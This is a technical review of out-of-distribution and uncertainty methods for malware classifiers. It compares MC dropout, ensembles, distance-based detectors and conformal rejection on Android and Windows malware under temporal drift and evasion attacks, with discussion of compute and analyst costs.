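The test set contains 2,709 files from 75 families absent from the training set, with at least ten files per family. This is more than seven times as many new-family files as EMBER2018 has. Joyce and colleagues combined them with 303,000 benign files and tested LightGBM, a malware classifier based on decision trees. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.899, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. They conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families.

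Part of that drop comes from the smaller share of malware, which lowers the area for random scores from about 0.5 to 0.009. A result of 0.899 is strong against that baseline and suggests that the classifier already labels many new-family files malicious. The area was only 0.572 on 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product had detected at first, even though malware made up a larger share of that test. An OOD detector would be most useful if it flagged the files that the classifier wrongly labels benign, whether or not their families are new.

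Joyce and colleagues tested only LightGBM and no OOD detectors. To use EMBER2024 with MalConv, researchers would again have to download the programs from VirusTotal. They could then train the second classifier on some of the 75 new families and test it on the others. A false-positive rate of 0.1%, the upper limit for production systems, corresponds to about 300 false alarms among the 303,000 benign files, which is enough to measure recall at that rate.

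## Testing on malware from other sources, later years and attackers

Li and colleagues (2021) tested MC dropout for Android malware detection on apps from a different source, apps from later years, and apps that an attacker had modified to avoid detection. Dropout usually made the classifier more accurate on apps from the other source. But most newer apps still got a low uncertainty score, and one attack got every modified app past two of the four dropout networks.

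### Four networks and six methods

The study combined four networks with six ways of producing probabilities, which gave 24 detectors. Each network examines an app differently:

- DeepDrebin uses features from Drebin, an Android malware study that also supplied the training data. Each feature is 1 or 0, depending on whether the app has a given property, such as requesting a certain permission.
- MultimodalNN counts how often features of five kinds occur, processes each kind in its own small network and then combines the results.
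- DeepDroid applies a convolutional layer to the sequence of instructions in the app's code, up to a limit of 700,000.
- Droidetec reads up to 100,000 calls to system functions with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time.

The six methods were an ordinary network, temperature scaling, MC dropout, a Bayesian network with normally distributed weights, an ensemble of ten networks, and an ensemble with weighted votes. For MC dropout, Li and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.4 and ten passes, and applied dropout to the convolutional and recurrent layers as well as the fully connected ones. They left out weight decay because it could reduce accuracy, so the Bayesian derivation, which requires it, doesn't apply to these detectors.

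The Drebin dataset holds 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps from before 2013. An app counted as malicious if at least four antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. On test apps from the same dataset, all 24 detectors had at least 98% accuracy. MC dropout raised DeepDrebin's accuracy only from 99.28% to 99.32%, but it improved the probabilities more, cutting the average negative log-likelihood from 0.100 to 0.033.

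### Apps from another source

For the first shift, Li and colleagues ran the same detectors on apps that VirusShare, an online malware collection, gathered in 2013. The same labeling rule gave 12,383 malicious apps and 340 benign ones. The table shows the accuracy in per cent and omits temperature scaling, which doesn't change the predicted labels.

| Network | Ordinary | MC dropout | Normal weights | Ensemble | Weighted ensemble |
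|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 63.96 | 74.39 | 82.69 | 61.76 | 59.49 |
| MultimodalNN | 69.02 | 64.38 | 58.17 | 72.66 | 61.73 |
| DeepDroid | 52.85 | 65.50 | 56.57 | 56.57 | 64.11 |
| Droidetec | 59.98 | 64.99 | 65.30 | 63.83 | 62.26 |

MC dropout helped three of the four networks and made MultimodalNN worse. Calibration changed in the same direction. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.359 to 0.274 for DeepDrebin but rose from 0.306 to 0.361 for MultimodalNN.

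No method was best for every network. Li and colleagues report one result for each combination and don't show how much it varies over repeated training runs, so chance may explain some of the differences. For MultimodalNN, two ensembles that differ only in how they weight their votes are 11 points apart.

The accuracy figures also depend on the unusual mix of apps. About 97% of the VirusShare apps are malicious, so a program that labeled every app malicious would be more accurate than all 24 detectors. Li and colleagues also give the balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on malware and the accuracy on benign apps. From the two figures, we can calculate that MC dropout raised the share of malware that DeepDrebin detected from about 63% to 74%. It also labeled 317 of the 340 benign apps correctly instead of 313. If only 10% of the apps had been malicious, these rates would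 give accuracies of about 89% and 91%, a gain of 2 points instead of 10. The improvement in malware detection is still substantial, but 74% is well below the share of malware that all of these detectors found in the Drebin test set, which was more than 87%.

### Rejecting uncertain apps

A detector can leave an app unlabelled when its uncertainty score is high. Li and colleagues set a threshold on predictive entropy, removed the apps above it and measured the accuracy on the rest. In use, the removed apps would go to an analyst. They measured entropy in bits, so the maximum for two labels is 1. A threshold of 0.3 accepts an app only if one label has a probability of about 95% or more.

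If wrong labels tend to have high entropy, a stricter threshold raises accuracy. For DeepDrebin, a stricter threshold helped more with MC dropout and normally distributed weights than with the ensembles. With an ordinary network, changing the threshold had little effect because many apps had an entropy of zero.

Rejection differs from OOD detection. Every VirusShare app comes from a different source than the training data, so in an OOD test all of them should have high entropy, including the apps that the detector labels correctly. In a rejection test, those correctly labeled apps should have low entropy. Li and colleagues didn't measure how well entropy separates VirusShare apps from Drebin apps, so there is no AUC to compare with the results for Windows malware.

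### Testing in order of time

Many malware studies split their files into training and test sets at random. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that this inflates results, using 129,000 Android apps from three years. A random split puts members of nearly every malware family into the training set, but a detector in use also meets families that did not exist when it was trained. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, set out three rules for a realistic test:

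- Every training app must be older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the benign and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test set must match the share in use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

They applied different test designs to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, taken from AndroZoo, a repository of more than 22 million apps collected from app stores. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for malware, for DeepDrebin and for a simpler linear classifier that uses the same features. Malware makes up 10% of every training and test set.

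| Test design | Linear classifier | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Test apps both older and newer than the training apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Benign and malicious apps from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All test apps newer than the training apps | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Training on older apps and testing on newer ones, as in real use, cut DeepDrebin's score by more than half. The share of malware in the test set mattered about as much. When Kan and colleagues kept this time order but trained DeepDrebin on 90% malware, its F1 score was 0.39 on a test set with 10% malware and 0.84 on one with 90%. The VirusShare test is far from meeting the third rule, which requires a realistic share of malware in the test set.

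The same rules should apply to an OOD detector. If the builder sets the alarm threshold on familiar files from the same months as the test files, the measured false-positive rate will probably be too low. A second classifier trained on OOD files from the test period would also use information that no one could have in practice.

### Two years after training

To test ageing, Li and colleagues used Pendlebury and colleagues' AndroZoo data, in which just under 10% of the apps are malicious. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on each month of 2015 and 2016, so this test follows the rules much better than the one on VirusShare.

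The detectors became much less accurate on newer apps. Ensembles outperformed three of the ordinary networks for several months, but then the advantage faded. The most robust detector was MultimodalNN with normally distributed weights, but its balanced accuracy was only about 80%.

Most apps still had low entropy, although an uncertainty score should help in this situation. The only exceptions were DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN with normally distributed weights, so MC dropout did not solve the problem for any of the four networks. Li and colleagues conclude that the methods calibrated the detectors poorly for newer apps.

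Low entropy for most apps can be reasonable, because about 90% of the test apps were benign and a classifier may have good evidence for labelling many of them correctly. Entropy was also somewhat informative, since accuracy was lower among the apps with high entropy. But high entropy stayed too rare, even as errors became common.

One likely reason is that much of what is new in an app never reaches the network, and running more dropout passes can't recover it. DeepDrebin has a fixed list of features, and a system function introduced in 2016 can't be on a list drawn up from 2014 apps. Kan and colleagues, for example, used apps from 2014 to choose the 10,000 most useful of more than two million features. A later app then looks like a combination of old features with some missing. DeepDroid and Droidetec also lose information by cutting off long apps.

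Missing features can also make the network more confident. If new malware no longer uses the functions that identified older malware, its features may resemble those of a benign app, and all ten passes may classify it as benign.

### Drift in newer data

Data from later years fits this explanation. For *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with no data for 2015. They trained four classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The table gives the neural network's results in per cent.

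| Test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 2016–2017 | 56.6 | 52.0 | 4.0 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.6 | 64.4 | 1.1 |

The classifier came to label most of the malware "benign" but raised few false alarms. Its performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was better from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. About 37% of the apps are malicious, which is too high a proportion for a realistic F1 score, but it doesn't affect the share of malware missed. Haque and colleagues measured this decline but didn't test whether uncertainty scores would have revealed it.

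In *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested uncertainty over a long gap by training Bayesian networks on the Drebin data and running them on 1,000 malicious apps from 2022 and 2023. They report that uncertainty, especially predictive entropy, revealed the change. However, they show this only in a graph and credit it to methods that produce more varied networks than dropout does. A company can learn from an average shift after ten years that its classifier needs retraining, but this doesn't show that the score can pick out individual unfamiliar apps after a few months.

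Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) ran a more demanding test in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about one in ten of them malicious, and retrained each classifier every month with 400 newly labeled apps. Their main comparison covers 16 combinations of a classifier and a confidence score over the 30 months from July 2022. None of the combinations uses MC dropout, but they include DeepDrebin with the ordinary softmax score.

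Even with monthly updates, DeepDrebin's average F1 score was 38.5%, and the best classifier's was 43.5%. An analyst who examined the 400 apps whose DeepDrebin labels had the least confident softmax scores each month would find 30% of that month's errors, compared with 12% for 400 apps chosen at random.

Herzog and colleagues also tracked the probability that a wrongly labeled app gets a higher uncertainty than a correctly labeled one. For DeepDrebin, this probability fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six. It fell for 13 of the 16 combinations, and one ended at 0.48, slightly worse than chance. On an older dataset from AndroZoo, with only 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's probability fell from 0.76 to 0.46 while its F1 score rose. Someone monitoring only the classifier's performance would not notice that its uncertainty score had stopped working.

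### When rejection makes the result worse

For nine of the 16 combinations, rejecting uncertain apps lowered the F1 score on the apps that remained. DeepDrebin's F1 score fell from 38.5% to 31.1%. This can happen even when the uncertainty score is good at finding errors.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious. The classifier detects 40 of them and also flags 20 benign apps, which gives an F1 score of 0.50. It then rejects the 50 most uncertain apps: 25 correct detections, 15 false alarms, 5 missed malicious apps and 5 correctly classified benign apps. The error rate falls from 8.0% to 6.3%, since 20 of the 50 rejected apps were misclassified. But the F1 score on the remaining apps drops to 0.33, because rejection removed 25 of the 40 correct detections and only 5 of the 60 missed malicious apps.

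The main problem is those 55 apps, which the classifier confidently labels benign. The lower F1 score doesn't mean that rejection was harmful overall. If an analyst labels all 50 rejected apps correctly, the F1 score for the analyst and classifier together rises to 0.60. Herzog and colleagues note that their measure leaves out the results of such a review. The measure is most relevant to a company that blocks or ignores rejected apps without examining them.

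Whether rejection helps or hurts can depend on the score used. With the same predictions from one classifier, rejecting apps by softmax confidence lowered the F1 score by 13.3 points, while rejecting them by a score that compares each app with similar training apps raised it by 4.1 points. This is a reason to test several scores from the same dropout passes, and to count rejected detections separately from rejected errors.

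Thresholds also rejected more or fewer apps than intended. Each month, Herzog and colleagues reset the threshold so that it would have rejected an average of 400 apps a month over the previous six months. That target was 11.7% of the apps on average, but the share actually rejected ranged from 8.9% to 23.6% depending on the method. An MC dropout detector could likewise double analysts' workload even if its threshold is reset every month.

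On Windows, Yumlembam and colleagues tested rejection on packed malware, which is compressed or encrypted to hide its code. The rate of wrongly accepted predictions was 22.8% when rejection used a single model's probabilities and 16% when it used an ensemble's uncertainty. Predictive entropy and expected entropy were better scores than mutual information, as in some of the image studies, although an ensemble's predictions usually vary more than those from dropout passes.

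### Malware modified to evade detection

Two studies that tested MC dropout against attackers got much more similar results than their conclusions suggest. Li and colleagues conclude that evasion attacks can make uncertainty scores useless, while Doan and colleagues report that Bayesian networks can detect modified malware by its uncertainty.

For each of two attacks, Li and colleagues obtained 1,100 modified apps from the malicious apps in the Drebin test set. The table gives the percentage of these that each network with MC dropout still labeled malicious.

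| Network with MC dropout | No attack | Stronger attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 96.55 | 0.00 | 69.18 |
| MultimodalNN | 97.18 | 0.00 | 85.64 |
| DeepDroid | 92.55 | 93.55 | 90.18 |
| Droidetec | 98.81 | 67.30 | 93.17 |

The stronger attack reduced DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN to 0% with all six methods. The average negative log-likelihood with MC dropout was 33.22, the base-2 logarithm of ten billion, so the average probability of "malicious" was at most about one in ten billion. This is probably the lowest value the software allows. For the average of ten passes to be this low, each pass must have given a probability of at most about one in a billion.

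Every pass agrees on the wrong label for these apps, as in the case described earlier, so no threshold on the output scores would catch them without also flagging nearly every other app. The hidden layers might still have varied between passes, but the study did not measure that variation.

DeepDroid was largely unaffected because the attack targeted the features DeepDrebin uses, while DeepDroid takes the app's instructions as input. Running two detectors with different kinds of input may therefore protect better than adding dropout to one, at least until attackers target both.

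### What the dropout figures show

Doan and colleagues trained their Android networks on about 152,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their dropout network used a dropout rate of 0.5 and ten passes. They compared it with a single network, a Bayesian network with normally distributed weights, an ensemble of ten networks, and Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD). SVGD trains ten networks together and pushes their weights apart so that they don't all converge to the same solution.

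They measured how well uncertainty separates modified malware from ordinary benign files. The table gives the range of AUCs across the amounts of modification they tested. The first row is for real apps that still work after modification. In the next three rows, the attack changed only the list of features the network receives.

| Modified malware | Single network, entropy | Dropout, entropy | Dropout, mutual information | Ensemble, mutual information | SVGD, mutual information |
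|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working Android apps | 0.50–0.70 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.63–0.68 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Android features, PGD-L1 attack | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.54–0.75 | 0.98 |
| Android features, BCA attack | 0.69–0.76 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Android features, Grosse attack | 0.69–0.76 | 0.86–0.91 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 |
| PDF files | 0.59–0.65 | 0.61–0.66 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.82–0.93 |

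The claim in the paper's title holds mainly for SVGD. With dropout, the AUC for mutual information was above 0.9 for two attacks but below 0.2 for PGD-L1, where the score usually ranked inputs in the wrong order. Mutual information from dropout is therefore not a general detector of modified malware. The PGD-L1 result agrees with the extreme confidence Li and colleagues found.

On the working apps, the most realistic Android test, dropout with predictive entropy had an AUC of 0.71 at the largest amount of modification. If the scores followed normal distributions with equal variance, as assumed in the earlier calculations, it would detect about 1% of the modified apps at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SVGD, with an AUC of 0.97, would detect about a third.

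Doan and colleagues also tested 1,001 modified Windows programs and report that the results were consistent with those for Android. They show the Windows results only as curves and don't list an AUC for each method.

The word "free" in the title means that detection doesn't make the classifier worse on ordinary apps. This is nearly true for dropout, which had an F1 score of 93.5% on unmodified apps, compared with 94.5% for the single network. Detection still takes extra computation, since every Bayesian method in the comparison uses ten predictions for each file.

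### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

The choice of score explains little of the difference. Li and colleagues judged the attacks by accuracy and calibration, while Doan and colleagues used predictive entropy and mutual information. But when every pass gives the same wrong label a high probability, both scores are low. For the working Android apps, dropout even did better with predictive entropy than with mutual information.

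The method of approximating the posterior matters much more. Replacing dropout with SVGD raised the AUC for mutual information against PGD-L1 from below 0.2 to 0.98. Doan and colleagues attribute this to greater variety among the networks, which is plausible because all dropout passes come from one set of learned weights. Their direct evidence is weak, however, because they measure variety by the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the mean prediction. As shown earlier, this is the same quantity as mutual information, so they show that mutual information is higher for SVGD but not why. Li and colleagues did not test SVGD, so their results don't contradict the most favourable ones in the later study.

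The attackers' knowledge also differed. In the study by Li and colleagues, the attacker had no access to the target and worked with a separately trained version of DeepDrebin, but the modified apps still defeated the target. Doan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the target, including its weights, which should make detection harder. But their tests don't always match that assumption. They took the modified Windows programs from an earlier publication, so no one could have designed those programs to fool their networks. For the working Android apps, they started from malware that the "base network" had detected, and it isn't clear whether they repeated the attack for each Bayesian method. If they designed the modified apps to fool only one network, the ten SVGD networks may disagree about them simply because the attack doesn't work equally well on all ten.

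Neither study describes an attack that also tries to keep the uncertainty score low. An attacker who knew about an SVGD detector would have a reason to try this, and the detector's AUC of 0.97 or more might then fall. Doan and colleagues write that they don't claim uncertainty alone is a strong defence. An attacker facing MC dropout may not need to try, because mutual information is always low once the average prediction is confidently benign.

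## Choosing between dropout and other detectors

MC dropout needs a network trained with dropout and, in its usual form, many forward passes for every file. Other detectors avoid one or both of these requirements but have their own, such as several training runs or a stored record of the training data. Few studies compare them with dropout on the same data, so the choice often depends on which requirements the builder can meet.

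### General methods

A deep ensemble is several networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. The detector averages their probabilities and computes the same scores as with dropout passes. Separately trained networks show disagreement that dropout misses, as in the gap in the regression data. But each network adds a training run, a set of weights and a pass over each file.

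BatchEnsemble is a cheaper variant in which all members share one weight matrix $W$. Member $i$ multiplies it, entry by entry, by the product of two learned vectors:

$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four BatchEnsemble members need 1,008,000 numbers, while four separate networks need 4 million. However, most of the benefit of using an ensemble is lost. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained four such members on handwritten digits and found that they made nearly identical predictions, even on OOD images.

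Distance methods compare a new file's embedding with those of the training files, usually at the layer before the output. The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding $\phi$ from the average training embedding $\mu$ is

$$d(\phi) = \sqrt{(\phi-\mu)^\top C^{-1} (\phi-\mu)}$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings. It adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 counts as 5 in the first but only 0.5 in the second. A common variant measures the distance to the nearest class average instead.

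A nearest-neighbour detector stores the embedding of every training file and measures the distance from the new file to the $k$-th closest one. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that first scales every embedding to length 1. This method doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster, which could help in malware detection because the "benign" class includes programs as different as games and printer drivers.

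Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a normal distribution to the embeddings of each class and flags files whose embeddings fall in regions of low density. It uses spectral normalisation during training to help keep familiar and unfamiliar files apart in the embedding space.

The energy score needs only the logits from one pass:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k} e^{f_k}$$

Familiar inputs should have lower energy. Unlike the softmax probabilities, the energy changes when all the logits shift by the same amount. The logits (4.6, 0) and (2.3, −2.3) give the same probabilities, but their energies are −4.61 and −2.31. This advantage disappears if a malware classifier has a single output for "malicious", which is equivalent to fixing the benign logit at 0. The energy is then the logarithm of the probability that the file is benign, so the score would rank files by how benign they look rather than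 how unfamiliar they are.

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) also needs only one pass. It applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers and replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises with the distance between an input's embedding and the training embeddings. The builder has to make both changes before training.

### Methods built for malware

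Transcend is a framework for rejecting a malware classifier's unreliable predictions. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed a faster successor called Transcendent. Both use conformal evaluation, which works with any classifier:

1. Choose a nonconformity measure, a number that is higher the less well a file fits its predicted class. For a neural network, this can be the negative of the predicted class's probability.
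2. Compute the measure for a set of labeled calibration files.
3. For a new file, find the share of calibration files in the predicted class that have an equal or higher nonconformity. This share is the p-value.
4. Reject the prediction if the p-value is below the threshold for that class.

If 50 of 10,000 malicious calibration files fit as badly as the new file or worse, the new file's p-value is 0.005. Barbero and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds to maximise the F1 score on accepted apps while rejecting less than 15% of all apps.

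The p-value depends only on the order of the nonconformity scores, so it can't add information that the nonconformity measure lacks. With softmax probability as the measure, conformal evaluation amounts to a separate percentile threshold for each label, and a sample from a new family still passes if the model confidently gives it a wrong label. A builder could instead use mutual information or cosine spread as the measure, in which case Transcendent would set the threshold for MC dropout rather than replace it.

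The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training file. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their Android data. Their fastest version trains on one part of the data and calibrates on the rest, and it took 11.5 hours. They also found that the original evaluation made detection too easy by joining two Android datasets. The KL divergence between the features of training and test malware was 697 in that evaluation, compared with an average of 190 in their own test on apps from later years.

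CADE is designed to find new malware families. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CADE*, train an autoencoder, separate from the classifier, on files with family labels. For a pair of files $i$ and $j$, the training loss includes the term

$$(1-y_{ij})\,d_{ij}^2 + y_{ij}\,\max(0,\, m-d_{ij})^2$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between their compressed representations, and $y_{ij}$ is 0 if they belong to the same family and 1 if they don't. The term pulls members of a family together and pushes different families at least a distance $m$ apart. A second term penalises errors in reconstructing the files.

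For a new file, CADE measures the distance $d_i$ to the centre of each family $i$ and computes

$$A_i = \frac{|d_i - \tilde d_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i}$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance of that family's training files from the centre, and $\mathrm{MAD}_i$ measures how much those distances typically vary. It flags the file if $A_i$ is above 3.5 for every family. Because of the absolute value, a file can also raise an alarm by being unusually close to a centre. With a median of 2 and a MAD of 0.3, a distance of 0.5 gives a score of 5.

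Yang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.95 on Windows malware from a security company, after training on 10 families and testing on 160 unseen ones. The F1 score depends on the share of test files that come from unseen families. If that share were 90%, flagging every file would also give 0.95. A detector that is separate from the classifier also may not respond to the same variation that makes the classifier fail, a weakness Sjögren and Trygg point out for anomaly detectors in general.

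*MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, December 2025) also measures distances from family centres. It models each family as a sphere in the embedding space and treats a file as familiar if its distance from at least one centre is within one standard deviation of that family's average distance. A second network combines this result with the file converted to an image and the output of an ordinary classifier. The one-standard-deviation limit is very strict. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about 32% of a family's own files would fall outside its range, although some might fall within another family's.

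The method reached an AUC of 0.911 on unseen families in one dataset and between 0.837 and 0.906 in four others. These figures need caution because Ige and colleagues write that training needs no OOD data, but describe training and validation sets that include OOD samples. They also report 0.940 as a false-positive rate in one table and as a true-positive rate in another.

### What each method needs

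The table applies to a network that is already trained, or about to be trained, as a malware classifier. The Transcendent entry is for its fastest version, with softmax probability as the measure.

| Method | Changes to training | Kept from the training data | OOD examples | Passes per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Dropout in at least the last layers | Nothing | None for a single score, some for a second classifier | Usually 10–100 |
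| Deep ensemble | Several training runs | Nothing | None | One per member |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | Averages and covariance | None | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | None | Every embedding | None | 1 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation | Averages and covariances | None | 1 |
| Energy score | None | Nothing | None | 1 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation and a new output layer | A covariance matrix | None | 1 |
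| Transcendent | Some files set aside for calibration | Calibration scores | None | 1 |
| CADE | A separate autoencoder and family labels | Centre and spread of each family | None | 1, plus the autoencoder |
| MAD-OOD | A second network and family labels | Centre and spread of each family | Some, by its own description | 1 per network |

"None" in the fourth column means that the builder can fit the detector without OOD examples. Measuring its recall still requires them.

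### Results on the same data

Ensembles consistently outperform dropout in image tests, with the higher AUC in all ten of the earlier comparisons from *OpenOOD* and Hofman and colleagues. Zamyatin and colleagues found the same with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. The AUC was 0.924 for an ensemble of four networks, 0.884 for four dropout passes and 0.893 for a single network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the ensemble wrongly accepted 20% of the house numbers, while dropout and the single network each accepted 32%.

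That comparison may be unfair to dropout. Zamyatin and colleagues write that they used dropout only at test time, so the weights had not adapted to it, and that four passes give a noisy score. The ensemble also took 75 minutes to train instead of 18 and had four times as many parameters.

Dropout did better on recordings of brain activity. Mulder and colleagues used three datasets in which people made or imagined one of four movements, or rested. They trained a separate network for each person on three of the classes and used the fourth as OOD data. MC dropout used 50 passes and predictive entropy, while the ensemble had five members. The table gives the median AUC for each dataset, with the number of people in brackets.

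| Detector | BNCI2014 (9) | Schirrmeister2017 (12) | Stieger2021 (62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| Softmax baseline | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Energy score | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.538 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| DDU | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |

Averaged over the datasets, dropout beat every other method by a statistically significant margin. Its lead was largest on the two smaller datasets. In BNCI2014, each network had only about 320 training examples, far fewer than a malware classifier has. On Stieger2021, which had the most data per person, dropout and the ensemble were almost equal. DDU may have done poorly partly because Mulder and colleagues applied spectral normalisation to only one layer.

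In 2021, Sjögren and Trygg compared MC dropout with several distance methods on images and text. Their own method, which measures an input's distance from a plane fitted to the training embeddings, had an average area under the precision-recall curve only 0.002 higher than MC dropout, but 0.055 higher than the simple Mahalanobis distance and 0.191 higher than the class-based version. However, the methods failed on different inputs. Most distance methods had an area above 0.95 for the shoes left out of the clothing data, while dropout and the softmax baseline were more consistent on blurred and badly cropped photographs. Sjögren and Trygg therefore suggest combining their method with others.

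Switching from dropout to an ensemble doesn't always help. On the synthetic data used by Grefsrud and colleagues, dropout and ensembles both gave uncertainty close to zero at points far from the training data. Two Bayesian models that weren't neural networks, a Gaussian process and a mixture model, did become more uncertain there. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compared ways of adding a Bayesian approximation to each ensemble member, and the best one for OOD detection depended on the dataset and the network.

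There is much less evidence for malware. In the Android tests by Doan and colleagues, ensembles separated modified apps from benign ones better than dropout did, but those tests were about evasion rather than new families. MAD-OOD's comparison with eight other detectors doesn't include MC dropout. MAD-OOD's AUC of 0.911 and MalConv's best result on new families, 0.793, come from different datasets with different kinds of input, so the gap between them doesn't show that MAD-OOD is the better detector.

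### The cost of scanning a million files a day

Suppose a scanner handles a million files a day and one pass of the classifier takes 20 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU). A single pass over every file then takes 5.6 GPU-hours a day. If dropout affects only the last layers, which account for a share $s$ of the computation, $T$ dropout passes repeat only that share and cost as much as

$$(1-s) + sT$$

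ordinary passes.

| Detector | Equivalent passes per file | GPU-hours per day | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Ensemble of ten | 10 | 55.6 | 3 |
| 32 dropout passes, whole network | 32 | 177.8 | 8 |
| 32 dropout passes, last 10% of computation | 4.1 | 22.8 | 1 |
| 32 dropout passes, last 1% of computation | 1.31 | 7.3 | 1 |

MalConv is an extreme case because nearly all of its computation is in the convolutional layer, so repeating only the fully connected part for dropout adds very little computation. Suppose MalConv represents each byte by eight numbers. Each of its 128 filters then needs 4,000 multiplications for a block of 500 bytes, and each filter's gate needs another 4,000. For a file of two million bytes, this adds up to about 4.1 billion multiplications. If the fully connected part has one hidden layer of 128 units and two outputs, each pass through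 it takes 16,640 multiplications. The 32 dropout passes together take about 530,000, or 0.013% of the number in the convolutional layer.

Running the last layers repeatedly doesn't require a network that was trained with dropout from the start. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) took a remote-sensing image classifier, trained only a new final section with a dropout rate of 0.2, and sampled that section 20 times.

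Distance methods also add little computation. With 128-number embeddings, a Mahalanobis distance takes about 16,500 multiplications. Comparing a file with 600,000 stored embeddings takes 77 million, which is about 2% of MalConv's computation on a large file. Storing those embeddings takes about 300 megabytes at four bytes per number.

Analysts' time is likely to cost more than the computation. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a million familiar files a day produce 1,000 false alarms. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day, which would require a false-positive rate of at most 0.008%. When setting thresholds, they allowed up to 15% of files to be rejected, which could send 150,000 files a day for further analysis. A detector with many false alarms is therefore practical only if another program handles most of them.

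### Which conditions favour which method

If a network trained with dropout is already in use, MC dropout is the easiest method to try. The builder should first measure the AUC of the softmax baseline with dropout switched off, since many dropout passes often do no better. If dropout comes only before the last layers, the extra passes take little compute, and it makes sense to also calculate a Mahalanobis distance from the embeddings fed to those layers, which can reveal an unusual embedding even when every dropout pass gives the same label.

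Someone training a new network has more options. If they have enough computing power, an ensemble is the better starting point, given its results on images. If they want to try DDU, spectral normalisation is worth including.

If rules forbid keeping training data, the builder can't use nearest neighbours. MC dropout, ensembles and the energy score need only the network's weights. Mahalanobis distance, DDU and CADE also need summary statistics of the training data, so the builder has to check that the rules allow keeping these statistics and compute them before deleting the files. Setting a threshold for any of these methods still requires some files similar to the training data, but these can be newly collected.

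With a few labeled OOD files, the builder can train a second classifier like the one Nguyen and colleagues used, and add a Mahalanobis distance or an energy score to the dropout scores it takes as input. With only ten OOD files, adding many scores increases the risk of overfitting. CADE is a better fit for a company that has thousands of malicious files with reliable family labels but no examples of the new families it wants to find. Labels can also help after an alarm. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* uses a related contrastive method to choose which apps analysts should label for retraining, and missed 9% of malware, compared with 14% for the best earlier method.

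When computing time is strictly limited, the choice depends on whether the limit applies to each file or to the total. Dropout passes can run in parallel, so 32 passes may meet a limit of 50 milliseconds per file if enough GPUs are free. If total computation is limited, the practical options are either a single-pass method or dropout in only the last layers. Dropout throughout the network is easier to justify for a small set of files that the scanner has already selected. But if the scanner selects files by their low softmax confidence, the dropout passes will never run on unfamiliar files that the classifier confidently labels benign.
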